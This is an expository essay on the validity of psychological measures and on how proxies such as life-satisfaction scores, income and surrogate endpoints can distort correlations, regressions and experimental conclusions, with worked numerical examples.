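The network can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the scale's variance reflects life satisfaction. Suppose the scale correlates at 0.40 with the weather on the day of the survey, which is not part of life satisfaction, and at 0.60 with a long interview that covers life satisfaction. Cronbach and Meehl's arithmetic for a test of creativity would imply that at least 16% of the reliable variance in the scores (0.40²) is irrelevant and, tentatively, that at least 36% (0.60²) is relevant. The share that reflects life satisfaction would then be between 36% and 84%.

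A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. If people who recover from a long illness score no higher on a satisfaction scale than they did while ill, the scale may not measure satisfaction, the theory that recovery raises satisfaction may be wrong, or the researchers may have run the study badly. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to revise the theory, provided that fresh data then test the revision. That is reasonable, but a determined researcher can use it to defend a poor scale for a long time.

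Borsboom mainly objects that psychology has nothing like the required laws, only what he calls "nomological sketchwork". Suppose we define life satisfaction as whatever rises with health and friendship and falls before suicide. Optimism and self-esteem fit that description about equally well, so the network doesn't pick out a single quality. Cronbach and Meehl had seen part of this problem. They accepted that an incomplete network leaves a construct vague, and expected psychologists to be able to say what anxiety is only once they knew all the laws involving it. This seems a fair reply if research keeps adding laws. But Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 programme, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

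### A quality that causes the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) replaced the network with two conditions. A test is valid for measuring a quality if the quality exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. Ana's scale is valid if people really differ in life satisfaction and these differences make some people score higher than others.

The argument for a causal account is that correlation has no direction. Borsboom's dissertation gives the example of a thunderstorm, where the loudness of the thunder and the brightness of the lightning will correlate almost perfectly because both depend on the size and distance of the discharge. A microphone still does not measure light. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales do not measure height. Correlation can also disappear when measurement is perfect. If every rod in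 a pile is 4.2 feet long, the readings do not vary and so cannot correlate with anything, but each reading is still correct.

Suppose that optimistic people are nearly always satisfied, and that answers to the five statements reflect optimism. The scale would then correlate with almost everything a satisfaction scale should, but on the causal account, Ana's score of 26 would still measure her optimism.

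The account also separates what is true from what people have reason to believe. *The end of construct validity* discusses old measures of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released. It seems better to say that these never measured phlogiston, because it did not exist. If validity were the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, they would have been valid until the theory collapsed.

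Formative indicators, such as income and education for socioeconomic status, do not meet the two conditions. Borsboom accepts this and says that researchers construct an index of status but do not measure it. A score that added up Ana's satisfaction with her job, home and health might also be such an index, and researchers would choose what to include based on convention and usefulness.

Borsboom distinguishes validity, which is like truth, from validation, which is the work of investigating whether a measure is valid. This is his reply to the objection that the two conditions don't help researchers find out whether they hold. A person is guilty if they committed the crime, even though a court can only weigh evidence. Similarly, a psychologist can suspect that a scale measures satisfaction before having a good theory of satisfaction.

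A second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Ana's mood on the day probably affects her score too, so by the same two conditions the scale is valid for measuring mood. Borsboom says that a good test blocks the influence of other qualities. But no questionnaire blocks it completely, and asking how much blocking is enough brings back the degrees of validity that he wanted to leave to statisticians. The first condition is also open to some doubt, because some people may have no overall judgement of their life until they answer a questionnaire.

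### Whether consequences belong to validity

Samuel Messick, by contrast, argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the interpretations *and actions* that people base on scores. So whether Ana's scale is valid depends partly on what someone means to do with a score of 26.

Suppose a city council opens counselling clinics in the neighbourhoods with the lowest average scores, but hands out the questionnaire only in English. Residents who read little English tick the middle of each row, so a neighbourhood of miserable newcomers looks moderately content and gets no clinic. Messick would count this harm against the validity of the scores because it comes from *construct-irrelevant variance*, which is differences in scores caused by something other than the quality being measured. Here the cause is how well residents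 read English. Harm can also come from *construct underrepresentation*, when a test leaves out part of the quality.

If the council instead measured satisfaction accurately and then closed the clinics in contented neighbourhoods, some people would suffer, but Messick would treat that as a problem of social policy. In his view, bad results make a test invalid only if they come from a fault in the measurement, which is a narrower claim than the slogan "consequences are part of validity".

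Borsboom objects that this uses one concept to answer too many questions, and that the goals can conflict. For example, a scale might work equally well in two groups with the same average satisfaction, with a random error variance of 10 in each, while satisfaction itself has a variance of 40 in the first group and 10 in the second. In the first group, differences in satisfaction account for 40/50 of the variance in scores, so someone who scores 5 points below average is probably about 4 points less satisfied than average. In the second group the fraction is 10/20, and the best estimate is 2.5 points. If the council wants to offer counselling to people with equal expected need, it has to use different cut-off scores for the two groups, which will look unfair to anyone refused help with the same score as a neighbour. The council has to choose between equal expected need and equal cut-offs,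 and a single verdict on "validity" would hide that choice.

Messick replies to such critics that values have always been part of testing, both in the choice of a name such as "competence" and in how scores are used. He argues that a unified concept of validity opens those values to debate. Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, adds that researchers can study a test's intended and unintended effects without taking on everything else that influences how people use the data.

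Part of this dispute is about what the word "validity" means. Newton and Shaw (2015), in *Disagreement over the best way to use the word 'validity'*, found no professional consensus. The textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests* follows the 2014 American testing standards, which are closer to Messick's view and under which validity depends on whether evidence supports a particular interpretation and use. Borsboom's question still seems useful to keep separate, because the council needs to know whether its scores reflect satisfaction before it can tell what kind of mistake it has made.

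### Whether satisfaction is a quantity

All of these accounts leave open whether numbers can describe life satisfaction. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1980s that psychologists simply assume that they can. In his view, whether a quality has quantitative structure is an empirical question, and a discipline that assigns numbers without testing for that structure has not shown that it measures anything.

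Length has the required structure because lengths can be added. If one rod is shorter than another, some third rod will make up the difference when laid end to end with the first. Nobody has shown that satisfaction works this way. Ana, who scores 26, may well be more satisfied than someone who scores 20, but that does not mean the difference in their satisfaction equals the difference between people who score 14 and 20.

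Whether scores measure amounts or only put people in order matters when comparing averages. Suppose two people in one town score 10 and 30, and two in another both score 19. The first town has the higher average, 20 against 19. Replacing every score with its square root keeps all four people in the same order, but the averages become 4.32 and 4.36, so the second town comes out ahead. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, neither ranking of the towns is more correct than the other.

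Mathematicians have developed a method, called *additive conjoint measurement*, of checking for additive structure in qualities that can't be laid end to end. An experimenter varies two factors and checks whether a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other. For Ana's scale, that would mean raising her satisfaction by just enough to cancel the effect of a more demanding statement. Borsboom agrees that such control would be the strongest possible evidence for a test, but points out that nobody knows how to manipulate a person this way. The chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests* cites Trendler, who goes further and argues that scientific measurement in psychology is empirically impossible.

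Borsboom replies that this confuses a way of testing for quantity with quantity itself. We can lay rods end to end because length is additive, but also because rods are rigid and, as he puts it, "pretty stupid", so unlike people they don't change their behaviour when someone measures them. A lack of experimental control therefore doesn't prove that satisfaction has no quantitative structure. It doesn't show that satisfaction has such structure either, so Michell's doubt on that point remains. Researchers can reduce the problem by preferring conclusions that hold however the scores are spaced, such as conclusions about the share of people who score below a fixed point.

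### What a wellbeing score leaves undecided

Governments and researchers often use life-satisfaction scores as a proxy for wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going for them. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, argue that a scale can pass the usual statistical checks for measuring wellbeing without anyone having asked what wellbeing is.

They think Cronbach and Meehl's approach is sound in principle, since it tests a scale against everything people know about the quality, including what philosophers have worked out, but they object that in practice researchers look mostly at correlations. For the Satisfaction with Life Scale, Diener's team found that one underlying dimension accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers. They also found a correlation of 0.43 between the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois and ratings from an extended interview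 about how active they remained and how far they directed their own learning. That correlation is adequate by the field's standards, but it supports the scale only if one already believes that active old people tend to be satisfied.

Alexandrova and Haybron then imagine two measures of wellbeing, A and B. Both correlate with money, health and friendship, but A correlates most with friendship and B most with money. Either pattern would look plausible, because common sense holds both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't. Both measures would pass validation, although at least one must be wrong about whether friendship or money matters more.

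In a large global survey, people's evaluations of their lives correlated more strongly with material prosperity, while their reported feelings correlated more strongly with being treated with respect, having friends to count on and choosing how to spend their time. Some researchers preferred the life evaluations because they were more sensitive to conditions such as income and good government. But if wellbeing consists in pleasure and the absence of suffering, as hedonism holds, that sensitivity may be a fault. More correlations cannot settle which measure is better, because the disagreement is about which correlations a good measure should have.

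The same neglect of theory can affect what goes into a questionnaire. PANAS, a popular 20-item questionnaire on mood, came from a long list of English mood words that was cut down statistically. The final version includes "attentive" and "alert" but not "joy" or "tranquillity". Alexandrova and Haybron want validation to include a further test for *normative validity*, which means that a measure reflects what is important about the quality being measured.

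Philosophers disagree about wellbeing too, so this test will often give no clear answer. Alexandrova and Haybron admit this and ask only that validation papers briefly discuss the issue, and that it count against a measure if no theory of wellbeing treats what it measures as important. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) raises a more basic challenge. Some moral philosophers hold that data can never justify revising a theory of what is good for people. To them, no amount of agreement between a questionnaire and other evidence will show that it measures wellbeing.

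Cronbach and Meehl noticed that the same evidence may convince one psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness and convince another that it does not, if the first includes repressed hostility in the term and the second means only open attacks on other people. The same difficulty arises with wellbeing. Suppose Ana has spent ten years caring for a sick parent and has learned to expect little. Her questionnaire score of 26 may accurately record how she judges her life. Someone who thinks wellbeing requires health and freedom will still deny that she is doing well, and a better questionnaire would not change their mind.

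Such disputes are partly about values. Replication Index's *How to Measure Happinesses* (2025) accuses some researchers of letting a romantic view of simple living lead them to build wellbeing measures that are unrelated to money, and calls the result politics. Anyone who favours a measure because it tracks money could also be accused of politics.

Researchers could agree on a definition by convention, but Lane (1988), in *The Theory/Concept/Indicator Problem*, asks who made the supposed agreement and when, and notes that it would need some further reason behind it. Researchers could also define wellbeing for one group at a time. In The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova gives the example of unaccompanied refugee children, who differ in many ways but nearly all need safety, sustenance and care. A measure of those three things would be a reasonable measure of their wellbeing,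 but a poor one of Ana's. Social scientists probably cannot avoid some choice of this kind because, as Lauderdale points out, they often define a concept as they measure it. They can at least say what they have chosen, for example by calling Ana's 26 "life satisfaction", which commits them to much less than "wellbeing" would.

### Prediction without a claim about the quality

Many people who use tests would consider all of this irrelevant. Cronbach and Meehl observe that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. According to *Validity in Psychological Tests*, this attitude dominated psychology between about 1950 and 1970, when psychologists generally considered a test valid if it predicted behaviour, whatever the reason.

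For some purposes, an indicator only needs to predict. Suppose a telephone helpline finds that callers who score below 15 on Ana's scale are three times as likely as others to call again within a month, and uses the scores to plan its staffing. The scores might reflect satisfaction, loneliness or a bad week, but the staffing plan would be the same. The helpline wants to forecast calls, and it can check the forecast by counting them over the next month. Messick makes the same allowance for a knowledge test that requires a lot of reading. If a job requires both knowledge and reading, the reading helps the test predict performance. It becomes a source of bias only when someone interprets a low score as a lack of knowledge.

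The defence fails when the helpline wants to change something. If low scores reflect loneliness, a befriending scheme might reduce the number of repeat calls, but if they reflect a habit of ticking low numbers, it probably won't. The correlation is the same in both cases. Cronbach and Meehl make a related point, that counsellors often have to forecast how someone will behave in a situation no study has covered. Without some idea of what the score reflects, a counsellor has no basis for applying it to a new case.

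The defence also works only if the predicted outcome is itself a valid measure. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. A test that predicted such ratings perfectly would reproduce any errors in them. If someone defends Ana's scale by saying it predicts how satisfied a therapist thinks she is, we still have to ask whether the therapist's rating measures satisfaction.

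## What happens to a statistical result when a proxy replaces the quality

Most researchers put a score into a correlation, regression or experiment without first settling such questions, then report the result as a finding about the quality itself. How misleading the result is depends partly on how much error the proxy contains, but often more on what that error is related to.

### Random error weakens correlations

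Imagine that life satisfaction and health truly correlate at 0.5, and that researchers measure both with questionnaires. As a number, reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between people. If the satisfaction scale has a reliability of 0.7 and the health scale 0.6, and the errors are random, the researchers should expect to see

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

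= 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.32

Health would then seem to account for about 10% of the variance in satisfaction instead of the true 25%. Random errors spread out each set of scores without changing how far the two qualities vary together. Because a correlation is calculated by dividing by that spread, the errors weaken it. Statisticians call this *attenuation*.

Recruiting more people does not help. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that this is a gap which "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen". With a hundred people the estimate will vary around 0.32, and with a million it will be almost exactly 0.32. Measuring each person several times does help, and researchers can also use the repeated measurements to estimate the true correlation.

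Random error does more harm in a predictor than in an outcome. Suppose each extra point of satisfaction goes with two fewer days of sick leave a year. If the satisfaction scores have a reliability of 0.7, a fitted line will show only 1.4 fewer days (0.7 × 2). If the errors are instead in the sick-leave records, the line will still show two fewer days on average, but the points will scatter more widely around it.

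The errors in two measures must be unrelated to justify the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that noise has made the relationship they found weaker than the true one. If a habit of agreeing with statements accounts for 20% of the variance in scores on each of two questionnaires, the scores will correlate at about 0.20 even if the qualities being measured don't correlate.

### Correlations do not carry over

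Even a perfectly recorded income is an imperfect proxy for status. Let income correlate with status at 0.6, and let the price of a person's car correlate with income at 0.7. It is tempting to conclude that people with expensive cars tend to have high status. But if a is the first correlation and b the second, the correlation between car price and status can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

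= 0.42 ± 0.57

which runs from about −0.15 to 0.99. Only part of the variation in income goes with status, and car prices may follow the other part. Perhaps the people who buy expensive cars are mostly those who earn a lot for their social position.

The online essay *When is correlation transitive?* proves this bound by treating each variable as an arrow and each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53°, and 0.7 to about 46°. If the arrows for status and car price lie on opposite sides of the arrow for income, they are about 99° apart, which is more than a right angle, so their correlation is slightly negative. If they lie on the same side, they are less than 8° apart and correlate almost perfectly.

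A positive correlation is certain only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If a is 0.6, b has to exceed 0.8, as *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* shows. If the two are equal, both have to exceed about 0.71, which is high for a proxy for a human quality. Langford, Schwertman and Owens give a real counterexample from baseball. Among New York Yankees who batted often, those with more triples (hits that take the batter to third base) had more base hits, and those with more base hits had more home runs. But triples and home runs were not positively correlated, probably because triples depend more on speed and home runs more on strength.

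The product ab, here 0.42, is a reasonable guess if nothing else is known about the three variables, because it is the average over all possible arrangements, but it is dangerous to treat it as a finding. *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019) took variables from a World Health Organization database that barely correlate, at 0.05 in one case, and looked for a third variable to connect them. An analyst who picks the most convenient connecting variable and multiplies the two correlations can report a much higher figure. If the original two variables are uncorrelated, that figure cannot exceed 0.5, because a² + b² cannot exceed 1.

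The same problem affects software that estimates people's states from their faces or bodies. Whitehill and Ramakrishnan (2018), in *Automatic Classifiers as Scientific Instruments*, considered a detector whose output correlates at q with a standard measure of, say, stress. If stress correlates at r with exam marks, the detector's output will correlate with marks at qr on average, but the correlation in any one study may be far from that average. They calculated the chance of getting a correlation with the wrong sign in two published studies. It was about 20% for a study that used a wrist sensor on 14 participants, and about 30% for one that used a detector of students' engagement on 20 participants.

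A correlation computed from a proxy can be highly significant and still have the wrong sign. Whitehill and Ramakrishnan's estimates of this risk assume that every pattern of error is equally likely, which they admit is unrealistic because real detectors have biases from lighting or the angle of the head. Under their assumption, the risk shrinks as the study grows, but a larger study would not reduce it in this way if the detector consistently classified tilted heads as bored.

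A predictor can also agree with a proxy because both depend on the same irrelevant evidence. Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, examined a score meant to flag requests that one language model refuses and another answers. The score compared the first 50 characters of the two replies, and the proxy searched those same characters for refusal phrases. They measured agreement by how often the score ranked a true case above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. The score reached 0.985 against the proxy but only 0.592 against a judgement of the complete replies. One model often opened with a stock phrase about its "thinking process" and refused later, which caused errors in both the score and the proxy.

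Weon and Kang warn that this result depends on contested judgements of what counts as a refusal, so they ran a cleaner test on whether answers to factual questions were correct. With 50 characters, the score's agreement with the proxy was 0.184 higher than its agreement with correctness. With 120 or more, the gap was at most 0.045.

### Adjusting for a proxy leaves some confounding

Children who take music lessons may get better marks partly because their parents have higher status. Status is then a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither affects the other. Researchers usually adjust for status in a regression, which in effect compares children whose parents have the same *recorded* status. Some real differences in status remain between those parents.

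Let lessons and marks each correlate at 0.6 with parents' status and have no other link. They will correlate with each other at 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). After adjustment for an imperfect measure of status, the false effect of lessons on marks is

c²(1 − R) / (1 − c²R)

where c is the correlation of each with status and R is the reliability of the measure. With a reliability of 0.7 this is 0.108/0.748, or about 0.14. In other words, children who are one standard deviation higher on lessons would appear to gain 0.14 standard deviations in marks from lessons that do nothing. A perfect measure of status would have reduced the effect to zero. A proxy that correlates with status at only 0.5 would leave it at 0.30, not far below where it started.

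Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated data for 120 summer days in which ice cream sales correlated at 0.49 with deaths in swimming pools, because both rose with the temperature. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the relationship. When they adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a proxy with a reliability of 0.4, the correlation fell only to 0.33. Ice cream sales still seemed to predict drowning in 92% of 10,000 repetitions that adjusted for the ratings.

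They also calculated how often researchers would find a false effect in more typical studies. The conventional rate is 5%.

| People in the study | Correlation of predictor and outcome with the confounder | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

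The largest studies give the most misleading results, even though their confounding is weakest. As with repeated readings of income, more data reduce only the random error. In the music example, a study of 100 children would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.34, which includes the correct answer of zero. With 10,000 children, the interval would be about 0.12 to 0.16, which excludes zero but looks more trustworthy because it is narrower.

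Sometimes the supposed confounder and the predictor are the same quality under two names. If two scales measure one trait with a reliability of 0.8, and the trait correlates at 0.5 with an outcome, a study of 300 people has a more than 65% chance of finding that each scale predicts the outcome independently of the other. The researchers may then conclude that the scales measure two different traits. Westfall and Yarkoni found signs of this in real data from 604 adults who had filled in two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, each questionnaire's measure of extraversion appeared to make a separate contribution to many behaviours. These separate contributions almost disappeared in a model that allowed for measurement error.

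Adjusting for a rough proxy is probably still better than not adjusting, at least with a single confounder and random error, since 0.14 is closer to zero than 0.36. With several imperfect control variables, even the direction of the remaining error is hard to predict. *The Perilous Use of Proxy Variables* used a European survey of older people to test different assumptions about how well such variables represent their constructs, and the estimates changed substantially. A small effect that remains after adjusting for a rough proxy is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

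### Errors that differ between groups

All the formulas so far can be worked out for a proxy whose errors are random. Differential error is harder to deal with because it can push a result in any direction. For the average difference between two groups,

recorded gap = true gap + difference between the groups' average errors

Consider two towns where researchers use illnesses recorded by a doctor as a proxy for ill health. Riverton has its own clinic, and its records are complete. Hillford's nearest clinic is an hour away, so each resident puts up with one illness a year without seeing a doctor. Depending on the true rates, the same fault in the records creates a difference, hides one or reverses one:

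| True illnesses per person, Hillford | True illnesses per person, Riverton | Recorded, Hillford | Recorded, Riverton | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Creates a gap |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Hides a gap |
| 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | Reverses a gap |

Correlating the records with true illness, the usual check, would not reveal the problem. The correlation across all residents is 0.97 in each of the three cases if the towns are the same size and true illness has a standard deviation of 2 within each town. The records are excellent for finding the sickest residents of Hillford but useless for deciding which town needs another doctor.

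Making decisions fair on the proxy doesn't necessarily make them fair on the quality. Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, studied a score that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a proxy for their health. They adjusted it so that patients who differed only in race would get the same prediction. Black patients still had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, and the adjustment narrowed the difference only slightly. Boeschoten and colleagues also note that switching to another proxy, such as the number of chronic illnesses, would not guarantee fairness on other aspects of health.

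Error can depend on things other than group membership. If unhappy people remember more of the bad things that happened to them, a study based on memory will overstate the link between misfortune and unhappiness. People who have received a treatment may describe themselves more favourably because they feel they ought to have improved. That would distort the results of even a randomised experiment, where chance decides who gets the treatment and confounding is normally not a concern.

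### Proxy outcomes in experiments

Medical researchers have studied proxy outcomes, which they call *surrogate endpoints*, more thoroughly than most because mistakes can kill people. A trial of a heart drug might record blood pressure after six months because waiting for enough heart attacks would take years.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition, which *Informed decision‐making* describes as the first formal statistical approach. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it has to account for the treatment's whole effect on it:

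P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

This means that once we know a patient's blood pressure, we learn nothing more about their risk of a heart attack by finding out whether they took the drug. If 4% of untreated patients with a certain blood pressure have heart attacks, so should 4% of treated patients with that blood pressure. If the figure for treated patients is 6%, the drug must be affecting their risk in a way that blood pressure does not capture, or the two groups must differ in some other way.

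Few surrogates are likely to meet the criterion. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines, considers it important in concept but of limited practical use. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a surrogate can meet the criterion for one treatment and fail it for another. For example, two drugs that lower blood pressure equally may have different side effects. A more recent version of the criterion, in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026), compares patients who share a surrogate value and characteristics recorded before treatment. This helps account for differences between patients but not for side effects.

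The worst case is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a well-known example. People with certain heart rhythm disturbances were more likely to die of heart disease, and a drug that reduced the disturbances was approved. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

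In the simplest model, where effects add up,

total effect = (effect on proxy × effect of proxy on outcome) + effect by other routes

A hypothetical drug might prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by steadying their heart rhythms but cause 25 in other ways. A trial that counted only rhythm disturbances would make the drug look successful, even though it would cause a net 15 extra deaths per 1,000.

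The paradox can occur even if the treatment works entirely through the proxy. Suppose researchers test a relaxation app and use hours of sleep as a proxy for wellbeing. Half the participants normally sleep 4 hours and half sleep 8. With the app, the poor sleepers get 3 hours and the good sleepers get 10, so average sleep rises from 6 hours to 6.5. Wellbeing increases with sleep for everyone, but the hour the poor sleepers lose matters much more than the two hours the good sleepers gain. If wellbeing out of ten is 2 after 3 hours of sleep, 5 after 4 hours, 8 after 8 hours and 8.5 after 10 hours, average wellbeing falls from 6.5 to 5.25.

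*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, people with a higher value on the proxy must tend to have better outcomes. Second, for any value of the proxy, the treatment must not reduce the share of people above it. The app breaks this condition because fewer people now sleep more than 3 hours. Third, among people with the same value on the proxy, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. The heart drug presumably failed this condition.

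Researchers can fully check these conditions only in a study that recorded the true outcome, but they use a surrogate to avoid recording it. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, stress that evidence from an old study applies to a new one only if the relationship between proxy and outcome has stayed the same. They suggest asking how much that relationship would have to change before an apparently helpful treatment became harmful.

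Approving a drug based on a surrogate, a measure that stands in for patients' health, can turn out well or badly. American regulators first approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later results showed that it also reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. Regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced visible plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it. A rule against all surrogates would have delayed patients' access to Jardiance, a useful drug.

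### When a weak proxy is good enough

Random errors in a proxy weaken a correlation but do not create one or reverse its sign, except by chance in a particular sample. Researchers just need a larger study to detect the correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% level, they need about 30 people. If attenuation reduces the correlation to 0.32, they need just over 70. Recruiting more people often costs less than using a better measure.

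Comparisons of averages can tolerate even more noise. If a proxy outcome has a reliability of only 0.25, an experiment needs about four times as many participants as it would with a perfect measure, but it will still give the right answer on average if the errors are unrelated to the treatment. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in describing how the technology company Meta checks its proxies. A noisy but unbiased proxy may give reliable totals, while one that is accurate on average can mislead if its errors are related to the treatment. Of the six uses the paper describes in detail, Meta accepted a proxy in four, which cover about 7,500 experiments a year, and rejected every candidate in the other two.

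A rough measure of status might be good enough as an outcome in a randomised experiment. As a control variable in an observational study, the same measure could produce a false finding, unless status is only weakly related to the predictor or to the outcome. Westfall and Yarkoni found that the false-positive rate stays at 5% when there is no confounding to remove, however poorly the control variable is measured.

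The best evidence for a surrogate endpoint is usually a record of similar treatments that changed both the surrogate and the true outcome. There is a fairly good case for approving a new blood-pressure drug on blood pressure alone if it works in the same way as five older drugs that all prevented strokes. The case is weaker for a drug that works in an unfamiliar way, even if it lowers blood pressure more.

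## Survey answers as indicators of wellbeing and attitudes

Researchers mostly measure wellbeing and attitudes by asking people about them, because there is no later event to check a measure against, as there is when doctors check whether people with high blood pressure go on to have more strokes. The answers are cheap to collect and often informative, but they also depend on the wording of the question, the questions before it and who is listening.

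### From a question to an answer

Suppose a survey asks Ben how satisfied he is with his life these days, and he answers 7 out of 10. He has to understand the question, recall or form a judgement, turn it into a number, and decide whether to give the interviewer that number. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) reviews how each step can introduce error, and also stresses motivation and social pressure. A bored respondent may do all four steps carelessly.

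Misunderstanding can be hard to detect. Ben and his neighbour may both rate their lives a 7, but if Ben takes "life" to mean his family and health and his neighbour takes it to mean money, they are judging different things.

People also rarely have an opinion ready in memory. In *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-report, Schwarz explains that they usually form an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which can depend on earlier questions. In an American experiment, fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if the interviewer had just asked about a baby with a serious defect. The order of the questions changed support by 19.5 percentage points among younger people, but made no difference among people aged 65 and over. Older people with poor working memory were probably less likely to have the earlier question still in mind. A researcher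 would therefore conclude that older people were more conservative about abortion if the question about the married woman came first, but would find no difference between the age groups if it came second.

The answer options can also affect what people report. In a German survey, 37.5% of people said they watched more than two and a half hours of television a day when the options ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4 hours". When the options ran from "up to ½ an hour" to "more than 2½ hours", 16.2% said so. People seem to assume that the middle of the list is typical and place themselves around it. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people also tend to choose the last one they hear. In a telephone survey about divorce law, moving "more difficult" to the end of the list raised the share of people choosing it by about 36 points among those aged 70 and over, but by about 5 points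 among those under 55.

Finally, people may edit their answers. Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau (2008) asked University of Maryland graduates about their academic records, which the researchers could check. Graduates reported embarrassing facts more accurately online than to a telephone interviewer. In *Happy talk* (2016), Dolan and Kavetsos found that people in Britain reported higher wellbeing by telephone than face to face. The OECD's guidelines for national statistics offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), add that people tend to give lower answers online, though the difference may be small. A government that moved its survey from the telephone to the web might therefore record a fall in wellbeing even if nobody had become less happy.

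### What the ladder brings to mind

Many wellbeing surveys use either a life-satisfaction question like Ben's or the *Cantril ladder*, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. The ladder question asks people to imagine steps numbered 0 to 10, with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst possible at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average answer.

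Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested how the question's wording affects people's interpretation of it. They randomly gave British adults one of five versions, then asked them to describe the top of the scale in their own words. With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words people used were about power or money. The share fell to about 11% without the ladder, and to about 7% without the words "bottom" and "top" as well. People who saw a version about "the most harmonious life" wrote more about relationships and peace.

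The ladder also lowered the level people wanted to reach, which averaged 8.4 among those who saw it and 8.9 among those who saw the same question without it. Fewer than a third of those who saw the ladder chose 10 as their preferred level, although analysts usually assume that everyone would like to reach 10.

Ladder scores were also more strongly related to people's sense of their social status than scores on the other versions. Some of that relationship may come from the format, because the status question also used a picture of a ladder. Most of the words people wrote about the original ladder had nothing to do with power or money, so it would be wrong to call it a measure of status. But researchers studying whether money improves wellbeing have reason to avoid a question that reminds people of money.

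The choice of question can also change a country's ranking. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compared answers to the life-satisfaction and ladder questions from people in 22 countries who had answered both in the same survey, the Global Flourishing Study. The two country rankings correlated at just under 0.6. Egypt ranked near the top for life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. Egyptians' most common answer to the life-satisfaction question was 10, whichever step they chose on the ladder.

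The wording explains at most part of the difference. When the Gallup World Poll asked people both questions, the two country rankings correlated at 0.92. But rankings based on the same life-satisfaction question correlated at only 0.56 between the Global Flourishing Study and another survey. Other features of the surveys, perhaps their other questions or their interviewers, seem to affect answers in some countries more than in others.

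Answers to the two questions agreed much more closely on which circumstances go with a satisfying life. The paper estimated how income, unemployment, marriage and other circumstances were related to each measure in each country. Only one of the 330 pairs of estimates showed a strong contradiction. Lazarsfeld's two indices of eminence showed a similar pattern.

### People who use the same scale differently

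Even if Ben and his neighbour understand a question the same way, Ben's 7 may represent the same level of satisfaction as his neighbour's 8. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured these differences in scale use with *calibration questions*, which should have the same answer for everyone. For example, they asked about 3,350 online workers to rate how dark some circles were, from 0 to 100. Someone who consistently gives higher numbers than others for the same circles may also give higher numbers for the same level of satisfaction.

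Their model describes each person's habits with two numbers, a shifter and a stretcher:

person's answer = shifter + stretcher × average respondent's answer

Someone with a shifter of 30 and a stretcher of 0.5 would answer 50 where the average respondent answers 40, and 70 where the average respondent answers 80. Both would answer 60 at the same point. The size of the problem can therefore depend on where most answers fall on the scale.

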